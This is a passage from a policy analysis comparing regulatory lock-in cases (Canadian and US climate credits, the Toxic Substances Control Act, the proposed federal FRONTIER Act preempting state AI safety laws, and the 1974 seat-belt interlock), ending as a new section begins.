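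The industrial system kept its legal framework, but this did not guarantee stringency, and the dispute shifted to how much the system would require. In May 2025 Alberta froze its industrial price at $95 a tonne instead of letting it rise, and credits traded for much less. In November the province agreed with Ottawa to work towards an effective price of $130.

### The US clean-energy credits

The United States tried to avoid the unpopularity of carbon prices with the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which offered tax credits for clean power, electric vehicles, batteries and much else. In Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, Eric Biber, one of Pahle's co-authors, argued in December 2024 that this should work because subsidies lead companies to make long-term investments, and those companies will then support climate policy to protect those investments.

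By most counts, well over half of the investment that companies announced under the act was in districts with Republican representatives. Many people therefore expected Republicans to protect the credits, even though none had voted for the act. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending energy tax credits. In July, however, all but two House Republicans voted for a tax and spending law that cut back many of the credits, so at least 19 of the signatories supported it. The law passed the House 218 to 214, and President Trump signed it on 4 July.

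| Credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended after 30 September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and insulation | Ended after 2025 |
| Wind and solar power plants | Projects had to start construction by 4 July 2026, or must be running by the end of 2027 |
| Hydrogen | Projects must start construction before 2028 |
| Factories making batteries and solar parts | Kept into the early 2030s, with new limits on ties to China |
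| New nuclear, geothermal and battery storage plants | Kept in full for projects that start construction by the end of 2033, with similar limits |
| Carbon capture | Kept |
| Low-carbon fuels, including biofuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029 |

Most of the credits that survived had backers whom Republicans already considered allies. Oil companies invest in carbon capture, geothermal companies use oil-drilling skills, and corn growers supply biofuel plants. Battery manufacturers also kept the credit that paid them directly, although electric car buyers lost theirs.

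The budget is another possible explanation. The law extended large tax cuts, and its sponsors wanted savings to offset them. Cutting the wind, solar and electric vehicle credits saved a lot of money because they were among the most expensive. Trump had also campaigned against wind power and electric vehicles, which made those credits harder for Republicans to defend than a credit for nuclear power.

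The constituency did have some influence on the wind and solar provisions. The House had voted in May to require most new projects to start construction within 60 days of the law's passage. The Senate allowed a year and dropped a proposed tax on projects with Chinese components, after objections from senators including Chuck Grassley of Iowa, which gets more than half of its electricity from wind. Three days after signing the law, Trump ordered the Treasury to tighten its definition of starting construction, which took back part of the concession.

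Voters put little pressure on their representatives to resist. In a Washington Post and University of Maryland poll a year after the act passed, 71 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it. Many of the factories were still only announced or under construction in 2025, so the people who might later work in them did not yet have jobs to defend. In *Uncertain Futures* (2023), Gazmararian and Tingley argue that communities are slow to support an energy transition partly because they doubt that governments will keep their promises. People with such doubts are unlikely to organise in support of a new subsidy, which makes it easier to remove.

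The cuts are a serious problem for the strategy of introducing subsidies first. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, a US study, found that a government that starts with subsidies still needs penalties of similar size later. Subsidies therefore make that later step easier only if they build political support. In the United States, that support was too weak after three years to protect many of the subsidies, let alone help pass a carbon price.

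But the vote was an imperfect test of how much Republicans valued the credits, because the same law prevented a large tax increase at the end of 2025. A representative with a battery plant in the district had to accept or reject the whole package. Defenders of a state AI law could face the same problem in Congress. Auditors might persuade their representatives to oppose a bill that only abolished audits, but still lose if the abolition were part of a tax or defence bill those representatives badly wanted to pass.

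## The Toxic Substances Control Act: a weak law that stood for forty years

Carbon prices attract opponents because companies and households can see what they pay, but the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required so little of the chemical industry that nobody with influence wanted to repeal it. Congress did not change its main provisions until 2016, although officials were telling senators by 1994 that the law did not work.

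### Old chemicals and the burden of proof

The act covers industrial chemicals, while pesticides, drugs, cosmetics and food additives have their own laws. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA, which could review it before it reached the market. Chemicals already on sale could stay on the market without a safety test. In 2006 GAO counted about 62,000 such chemicals, out of more than 82,000 on the EPA's list.

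The EPA could order a company to test one of these chemicals only if the agency already had evidence of possible danger, or of large-scale production and exposure. After almost three decades, it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had itself reviewed about 2 percent of the 62,000, according to a summary of GAO's findings by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005). Companies had little reason to volunteer more tests, because a bad result would have given the EPA the evidence it lacked.

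To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", a term the act did not define. The agency had to weigh the harm against the economic cost of a restriction and choose the "least burdensome" restriction that gave adequate protection. To do this well, it needed to know how many people the chemical harmed, which often required tests that it could not order without some evidence of harm.

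GAO's *Chemical Regulation* counts only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals that the EPA restricted under these provisions: PCBs, CFCs in spray cans, dioxin, hexavalent chromium and asbestos. Congress had named PCBs in the act, so the EPA did not have to prove they were dangerous.

An exemption for existing products would matter less for AI than for chemicals, because developers replace most models within a year or two, while a chemical can stay on sale for decades. The burden of proof would matter just as much, because an agency that had to show a model was dangerous before ordering an audit might need the audit to get that evidence.

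### The asbestos ban

The EPA used asbestos as its test case. Doctors already knew that the fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, and by low estimates asbestos killed about 300,000 Americans over the twentieth century. The agency first gave notice of a possible rule in 1979. Ten years later it banned all but the most essential uses, and manufacturers sued. In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

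Rothschild's *Unreasonable Risk* (2023), a history of the case based partly on the EPA's internal records, sets out the court's reasons. The agency had not quantified many of the health benefits, and the judges held that unquantified benefits could not justify unlimited costs. The agency had also compared the ban only with doing nothing, but the judges held that it had to show milder options were inadequate before imposing the strictest one.

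That could require a great deal of analysis. Suppose a rule covers 20 products, and the agency could choose among five milder measures for each, such as warning labels or limits on quantity. It would have to estimate the cost and the lives saved for 100 combinations before it could ban all 20.

The following month the court clarified that the EPA could still ban products already out of production (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). The ban on new uses of asbestos also survived. The remaining parts of the rule therefore cost existing manufacturers almost nothing.

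EPA officials and many environmental groups concluded that the act made it impossible to ban anything. Rothschild disagrees. She found that the main cause of the ten-year delay was the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which held up the ban after lobbying by the asbestos industry. The EPA then weakened its case by ignoring risks to the general public, leaving out some known diseases and assuming that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure. Its officials also refused to put a monetary value on the deaths the ban would prevent. Rothschild argues that the standard values of the time would have shown that the ban's benefits exceeded its costs.

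Her evidence undermines the claim that weighing costs and benefits doomed the ban. The EPA's choices made the ban harder to defend. But the act also made a ban difficult, because even with better figures for the benefits, the EPA would have had to compare it with milder measures.

### Why the law lasted

The Toxic Substances Control Act cost the chemical industry little and let it tell customers that the EPA oversaw its products. As one would expect under lock-in, the industry's main lobby, the American Chemistry Council, maintained for years that the EPA already had the powers it needed.

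At Senate hearings in 1994, Representative Michael Synar called the Toxic Substances Control Act the EPA's "biggest underachiever". But reformers now had to persuade colleagues to reopen a technical statute, which was probably harder than drawing attention to a danger that no law covered. They also had few allies with a stake in the act. It produced little of the kind of public data that won defenders for the Toxics Release Inventory.

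General deadlock in Congress explains only part of the delay. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1996 but left the chemicals law as it was. For twenty years after 1996, Congress passed no comparable amendment to any major environmental law, so the chemicals law was no longer unusual in going unamended.

The EPA also stopped trying to ban existing chemicals. In 1992 an official told Congress that the asbestos ban was "not a dead issue", but by 1994 the agency told GAO that, after the court decision, it would most likely not attempt comprehensive bans under the act. Rothschild argues that the agency then waited for Congress to fix the law when it could have redone its analysis. Its staff wrote no new bans on existing chemicals for the next 25 years, so they had little chance to learn how to write one that would survive in court.

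With asbestos, the delay did less harm than it might have, because lawsuits drove many manufacturers to stop using it. But companies could still legally import and use it. Recent studies estimate that asbestos kills more than 40,000 Americans a year. A ban in 1991 would have come too late for many of these people, since the cancers often take decades to appear.

### Whether Congress could have done better in 1976

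Defenders of the 1976 compromise can point out that Congress had been considering chemical bills since 1971. Both chambers passed versions in 1972 and 1973 but could not agree on how far the government should review chemicals before sale. If sponsors had insisted on tests for every chemical already in use, they might well have got no law at all.

The act also had some value, because it made the EPA compile a list of the chemicals in commerce, which the agency did not have before. When Congress reformed the law in 2016, it told the EPA to find out which listed chemicals companies still made, and about half were active. By GAO's count, roughly 20,000 chemicals had joined the list since reviews began. All of them were subject to the new-chemicals programme, which gave the government a chance to intervene before anyone had built a business on them.

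The law was stricter on new chemicals than on existing ones, which gave existing products some protection from competition. A company with a safer substitute had to get it through EPA review, while the older, more dangerous chemical faced no review.

Pesticide law is some evidence that Congress could have passed a tougher Act. In 1972 Congress strengthened a system that requires manufacturers to support a pesticide's registration with evidence, which shows that it would sometimes put the burden of proof on industry. The comparison is imperfect, because pesticides already needed federal registration and there were far fewer of them than industrial chemicals.

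Congress might also have kept the exemption for old chemicals but required the EPA to review a fixed number each year. That would have demanded less than universal testing, and the agency could not have postponed it indefinitely. The 1976 sponsors were probably right to compromise, but they may not have needed to accept a law with no timetable. If Congress had passed no law in 1976, it might have passed a stronger one after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, or only the disclosure rule that created the inventory.

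### What broke the lock-in

State laws eventually gave the industry a reason to want a new federal law. By the 2010s, states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, including bans on certain flame retardants and plasticisers. A manufacturer that sells nationwide cannot easily make a different product for each state, so it often follows the strictest rule everywhere. After Maine banned the chemical BPA from some children's products, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all its products.

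This was possible because the 1976 act restricted state rules on chemicals the EPA had regulated but still let states ban those chemicals outright. The EPA also regulated so few existing chemicals that the restriction hardly mattered. If Congress had barred state action more completely in 1976, companies would have had much less reason to negotiate forty years later.

Foreign rules and retailers added to the pressure. The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, requires companies to submit safety data on chemicals they sell there in quantities of at least a tonne a year, including those already on the market when it took effect. Many American exporters therefore had to produce data that US law did not require. In 2013 Walmart and Target announced policies to move suppliers away from certain chemicals. Those companies probably became less attached to the old US law because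 it no longer spared them from testing or reassured their biggest customers. But pressure from REACH and retailers does not explain why the industry wanted a federal law that overrode state laws.

Congress reformed the law in June 2016 by passing the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which the House approved by 403 votes to 12. The act requires the EPA to review existing chemicals and decide, without considering cost, whether each poses an unreasonable risk. If one does, the agency must restrict it enough to remove that risk, but still considers cost when choosing how. Congress also deleted the "least burdensome" clause and let the EPA order tests without first finding a risk.

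### What the states lost

In return, Democrats accepted much broader limits on state authority. Once the EPA finds that a use of a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states may not restrict that use. Where the EPA has imposed restrictions, states generally may not go further. Barring stricter state rules through federal law is called ceiling preemption, and some federal AI bills contain it too.

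The industry had wanted stronger limits on state action. An early draft would have stopped states from acting as soon as the EPA began to study a high-priority chemical, and its opponents included eight state attorneys general. The final law gives states up to a year and a half to act after the EPA announces a study. It preserves restrictions that were in place before 22 April 2016, allows the EPA to grant waivers, and does not affect state air and water laws.

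Rothschild thinks Democrats made a bad trade because they had misunderstood the asbestos case. They gave up state authority in exchange for removing cost from the risk decision, but an agency that doesn't consider cost can still reach a weak decision by ignoring exposures or assuming that workers wear respirators. She finds that the EPA did both during President Trump's first term. A finding of no unreasonable risk could then also prevent states from acting.

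She would have preferred a law that made companies prove that a chemical's benefits outweighed its harms. But Congress did not pass the bill reformers proposed in 2010 to put that burden on industry. Even after forty years of experience, and with the industry taking part in the negotiations, reformers could not shift the burden of proof for chemicals already on the market.

### The reformed law in court

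The 2016 act has produced more restrictions in ten years than the original law did in forty, but several may not last. The clearest example concerns methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers that can kill people who use it in enclosed rooms. The EPA's narrow 2019 rule on consumer paint strippers survived a court challenge. In 2024 the agency issued a much stricter rule that phased out all but 13 of the solvent's uses. The Fifth Circuit struck that rule down on 15 September 2026, as National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) reports.

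The judges held that the EPA must assess each use of a chemical separately and consider evidence that workers wear protective equipment. They also criticised the EPA's short-term exposure limit of 16 parts per million, which relied on one study of twelve people. The workplace safety agency's limit was 125 parts per million. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*, the court ruled that "unreasonable risk" must allow for some risk.

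The judges also objected that the EPA had not seriously considered alternatives to banning most uses. The same court had made a similar demand in 1991, but that decision relied on the "least burdensome" clause, which Congress had since deleted. A change of government had also weakened the defence of the ban. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the EPA told the court it would no longer defend two of its earlier positions.

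The table shows the state of six restrictions in late 2026. It draws on National Law Review and on Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

| Chemical | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Methylene chloride | Fifth Circuit struck down the 2024 rule |
| Chrysotile asbestos | 2024 ban in force after the Fifth Circuit dismissed all challenges |
| Perchloroethylene | Lawsuit on hold while the EPA revises the rule |
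| Carbon tetrachloride | Lawsuit on hold; the EPA plans to amend the rule |
| Trichloroethylene | Lawsuit continuing in another appeals court |
| DecaBDE, a flame retardant | Another appeals court sent the rule back because the EPA had not justified leaving some exposures unregulated |

The asbestos ban survived because the Fifth Circuit ruled on 19 November 2026 that none of the trade associations, unions and health groups challenging it had shown the kind of harm that would entitle them to sue (*Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*). The judges did not decide whether the ban was lawful. It covers only certain uses of one type of asbestos, but it is the first asbestos ban since 1989.

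The stricter law has also drawn opponents that the old one never had. In early 2026 Republicans in both chambers published drafts to loosen it. The Senate draft focused on speeding up approval of new chemicals, while the House draft would also have required the EPA to consider only exposures that were "more likely than not" to result in unreasonable risk, according to Mondaq's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). At a Senate hearing in March, Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, said that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year. Congress postponed the amendments before the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. It extended the EPA's authority to charge companies fees under the act, but only until 11 December.

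## The FRONTIER Act and the override of state AI laws

The chemical industry accepted a stricter federal law in 2016 partly because it would stop states from going further. Technology companies have wanted similar protection from state AI laws, and by July 2026 members of Congress or the White House had tried five times to provide it. The first attempt offered no federal safeguards in exchange, but the fifth, the FRONTIER Act, would regulate the largest developers more strictly in most respects than any state does.

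When Congress overrides, or preempts, state law, the effect depends on whether the federal law sets a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and a state wants the report within 24. Under ceiling preemption, the state has to accept 72 hours. Under floor preemption, the federal law sets only a minimum standard, so the state can keep its 24-hour deadline but cannot allow 15 days.

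A federal law that bars stricter state rules can make a modest standard permanent, even when a state's legislators want a stricter one. If Congress had copied California's SB 53 in late 2025 and barred stricter state laws, Illinois could not have required audits in 2026, even though nobody in its House voted against them.

### Four attempts before the FRONTIER Act

The 2025 tax and spending bill that cut the clean-energy credits also contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, until the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, since senators who liked the idea had little reason to vote to keep it once it was sure to lose. But senators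 could vote on the moratorium separately from the tax cuts, while House Republicans who wanted to save the energy credits had to vote on the final bill as a whole.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme. This pressure may have had some effect even without a court ruling, since Colorado rewrote its AI Act while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over it.

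On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which existing federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, opposed both moves. It argued that neither the president nor the commission had the power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress does have that power, so this argument would not help EPIC against a federal statute.

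The Great American AI Act was the first of these proposals to combine preemption with detailed duties for frontier developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its main subjects as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. In exchange, it would have preempted state laws for three years. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording could preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

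One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. They expected technology companies to use it in court to challenge many kinds of state laws.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

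Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions and introduced them on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Like the state laws, the bill would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and receive incident reports.

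The FRONTIER Act includes two kinds of outside check. A yearly audit would establish whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. The largest developers would also have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The table compares these checks with the Illinois audit.

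| | Illinois SB 315 audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Start | January 2028 | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first licence to a verifier with capacity |
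| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Report at least every six months |
| Main question | Does the company have the required framework and follow it? | Does the company follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

A developer that ignored the federal audit duty for 30 days could owe $30 million, ten times the highest penalty in Illinois. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state frontier law contains a similar power. A first suspension order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

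The bill defines a reportable incident more broadly than California law does. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. But the public would learn little from these reports, because the Under Secretary would give Congress only an anonymised annual summary, which investors could not use to compare developers.

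State laws influenced the bill. Its audit clause repeats, almost point by point, the Illinois rules on auditors' competence, independence and fees, which the state's governor had signed 17 days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill. The federal drafters took the states' text and added verification and emergency orders, which supports the idea that mild laws can lead to stricter ones. But the bill would also stop states from writing more provisions of this kind for federal drafters to use.

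### What section 9(b) would forbid

Section 9(b) says that no state or local government may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of three areas:

- disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risks, including test results
- audits and other outside checks related to those risks
- reports to government of safety or security incidents

Four savings clauses limit the ban. States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, such as fraud laws. They could regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, as long as the rules impose no duties on developers over how they build, test or release models. They could also protect minors and set rules for AI that state governments buy or use.

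The bill does not define "new", which is ambiguous. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. Illinois could argue that an audit identical to the federal one adds nothing new. However, the phrase "adopt or enforce" suggests that existing laws are included. The sponsors also meant to override both states' laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. A court might still give the summary little weight, because Congress would be voting only on the bill.

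The ban also extends to developers that the federal duties would not cover. Under section 9, a developer is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, and the clause on incidents covers any "AI model". If thieves stole a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the federal law would not require a report, because training took half as many operations as the smallest frontier model. The state apparently could not require a report either.

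Some of the strictest state rules might survive because they don't require disclosure, audits or incident reports. Examples are a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, as in California's vetoed SB 1047, and a duty to build in a shutdown switch. A state could perhaps prohibit a dangerous release, but it could not send in an auditor to find out whether one was about to happen. Developers would probably argue that a state ban interferes with the federal system of emergency orders, and a court would have to decide.

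### The Illinois audit under the bill

If Congress passed the bill as introduced, Illinois probably could not enforce its audit requirement on any private developer. None of the bill's savings clauses covers the requirement, because it singles out AI developers and concerns how they manage catastrophic risk. Illinois might still be able to require an audit from companies that want to sell AI systems to the state.

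Most of the companies covered by the Illinois law would still face an audit under the federal bill, because its requirement is so similar. But the two cover slightly different companies. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI development over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. A start-up with little revenue and $2 billion of spending would need one under the federal bill but not in Illinois. The federal test may be better, since danger depends more on the AI a company builds than on its revenue.

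A bigger problem is that section 9 has no delayed start, so state duties would lapse as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework requirement from that day, and no federal one would apply until July 2028. Illinois would lose the audits due to start in January 2028. The 2016 chemicals law handled this better by leaving older state restrictions in place.

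The bill's strictest duty, the requirement to have a verifier, could take much longer to apply, because it would begin only a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first suitable verifier. An administration that disliked the requirement could delay licensing indefinitely, and section 9(b) would meanwhile stop states from imposing their own version. State attorneys general could not license a verifier themselves, though they could sue to enforce the federal duties once those applied.

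The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. Allowing increases is reasonable because the number of models above 10^26 operations is growing quickly and some will not be dangerous. But as training methods improve, models trained with less computing power may become dangerous too, and covering them would take an act of Congress. The bill can adapt in some ways, since the Under Secretary could tighten the minimum requirements for safety frameworks each year. But its rules on which developers are covered reverse the approach of the Montreal Protocol, whose parties could tighten limits more easily than they could cancel them.

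Trahan's office described the July bill's preemption as narrower than the June draft's. It covers a narrower subject, but it has no end date, whereas the draft's freeze would have lasted three years. Once the freeze ended, states could have responded to outdated federal rules without asking Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to wait for Congress to act, and people who wanted a better chemicals law waited forty years for that.

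### Trahan's floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that sets a federal minimum instead of a maximum. It would preserve state laws more protective than the federal act and override weaker ones. By early December she had not released the full text, so it is unclear who would decide which state laws are more protective.

Without a special procedure, the courts would decide whether a state law is overridden. A developer that objected to the law would sue, and different judges might reach different answers. Congress could instead give the decision to the Under Secretary, who would know more about AI but would answer to an administration that might want fewer state laws. Congress could also require a state to apply for approval before its law took effect, so that the state would bear any delay, or it could presume that a state law is valid until a developer proves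 otherwise.

The comparison can be difficult. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but counts only incidents that injure someone. Its deadline is stricter than the federal 72 hours, but its definition of an incident is weaker. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might strike down the state law, including its deadline. A judge who compared them provision by provision could keep the 24-hour deadline for injuries and apply the federal rule to everything else. The second method fits the idea of a floor better, but it gives developers more rules to follow.

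### What each side would give up

Companies would give up the most under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and would get one set of rules in return. The case for a single standard is reasonable, because developers usually release the same model across the country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for people who cannot vote there. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents a uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulation.

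The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, but the FRONTIER Act would override only rules on catastrophic risk and incidents, which so far apply to a few very large companies. The Act could therefore produce only a small part of any such saving.

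Matt Schruers, who runs the association, gave other reasons at a panel on 1 December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers was worried about the costs for small businesses and about conflicting rules on age verification. Section 9(b) would do little about either, because the frontier laws exempt small companies from their main duties and the bill leaves states free to protect minors. His members may therefore think the bill requires a lot in exchange for preemption they would hardly notice. Schruers did not reject audits, but said that lawmakers should first define what an audit measures.

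On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, so it does not change state laws.

Several AI safety groups liked the July bill despite its ceiling. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to *What They're Saying* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Secure AI Now and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) each considered it the strongest federal proposal so far. Encode AI thought it was much better than the June draft but said important issues remained. Trahan's office chose these statements to promote the bill, so they do not show what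 safety groups as a whole thought.

Their position makes sense if they expect Congress to override the states eventually, since a later Congress might offer less in return. Audits under the bill would benefit residents of every state. A federal statute is hard to repeal, and the verifiers and the Under Secretary's office would also defend this one. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought that federal third-party evaluation would quickly build the government's ability to understand what happens inside AI companies.

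AVERI objected to the gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones, and asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their replacements were ready. That change would add little burden for developers, since they would only have to keep following laws that already bind them. It would also give them a reason to want the Under Secretary to finish the rules on time.

State legislators have more to lose, because a ceiling would take away their power to respond when federal rules fail. Doug Fiefia, whose disclosure bill died in Utah after the White House opposed it, signed the June letter against the three-year freeze. He was still criticising the freeze at the December panel, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, which has no time limit.

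Fiefia's position is more mixed than the letter suggests. He told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep control of matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Section 9(b) divides responsibility in much the same way. But he also plans to bring back his Utah bill, though the section would forbid its main duties. He may be willing to leave catastrophic risk to Congress only once Congress has acted on it.

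EPIC's director, Alan Butler, told the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. He would leave the remaining disputes to ordinary conflict preemption, under which a state rule gives way if a company cannot obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's goals. If federal law were as strict as the strictest state's, companies would have nearly uniform rules at first, even without a ceiling. They would still need a ceiling to protect them from stricter state laws passed later.

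### The bill after the 2026 elections

In December 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced and that no further action had followed by September. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January.

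The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The roundup cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Besides the floor, the revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

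Democrats can pass such a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Trump has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws, so he would have little reason to sign a bill that protected the strictest of them, unless it gave him something else he wanted. None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

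Some Democrats want to go much further than Trahan. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, has won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

Deadlock in Congress would leave the state laws in force. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so states may add to those laws before Congress acts. Companies that want a single national rule could then have to concede more to get it than they would have under the FRONTIER Act in July.

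## The 1974 seat-belt interlock: a strict rule whose repeal left a ban

Democrats who want more than the FRONTIER Act could win a strict federal law and see it repealed soon afterwards. Australia's Parliament repealed the carbon price but left later governments free to price carbon again. The US Congress went further in 1974, when it repealed a strict rule on seat belts, barred car safety regulators from reissuing it, and banned a milder measure they had already been using.

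Under the strict rule, a car of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in its front seats had put on their belts. A device that blocks a machine in this way is called an interlock.

### A substitute for airbags

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for American cars. From 1968 its Standard 208 required seat belts in every new car, but few people wore them. The National Academies cite a survey of cars from the next few model years in which at most 16 percent of drivers wore only a lap belt and at most 6 percent wore both lap and shoulder belts.

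The agency then turned to "passive restraints", which protect occupants without requiring them to do anything. These were airbags and automatic belts, which stayed attached to the door and closed around the occupant. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, recounts that in 1972 the agency ordered passive protection for front seats in all cars built after 15 August 1975. For the two years before that, carmakers could either fit passive restraints early or fit ordinary belts with an interlock, and most chose the interlock.

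NHTSA had already tried a milder rule. From January 1972, it required cars without passive restraints to have a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. The interlock defeated both tricks because it registered a belt only if someone sat down and then latched it or pulled it out more than four inches.

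NHTSA did little testing before it imposed the interlock nationwide. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study requested by Congress, found only one earlier NHTSA-funded trial, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50 percent in cars with a buzzer and 56 percent in cars with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

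### How drivers responded

The interlock could keep a car from starting even when everyone in it was belted. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes this happening when groceries were on the passenger seat. Drivers also had to buckle up just to idle the engine or move the car a few feet.

The interlock worked at first. In *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems*, Robertson (1975) observed drivers at 138 sites in and around six cities.

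| Cars observed | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972 models with no reminder | 23% |
| 1972 models with a buzzer and light | 25% |
| 1973 models with a buzzer and light | 28% |
| 1974 models with an interlock | 59% |

A NHTSA survey of 19 cities found an even larger difference in belt use, 67 percent in 1974 models against 28 percent in 1973 models. But many owners soon disconnected or bypassed the interlock. In a survey after the repeal, reported by Automotive Fleet, belt use was 29.2 percent in 1974 models and 21.1 percent in 1976 models, which had no interlock. The surveys covered different places, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the gain appears to have disappeared within a few years, and few drivers seem to have formed a habit of wearing belts.

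### What Congress took away

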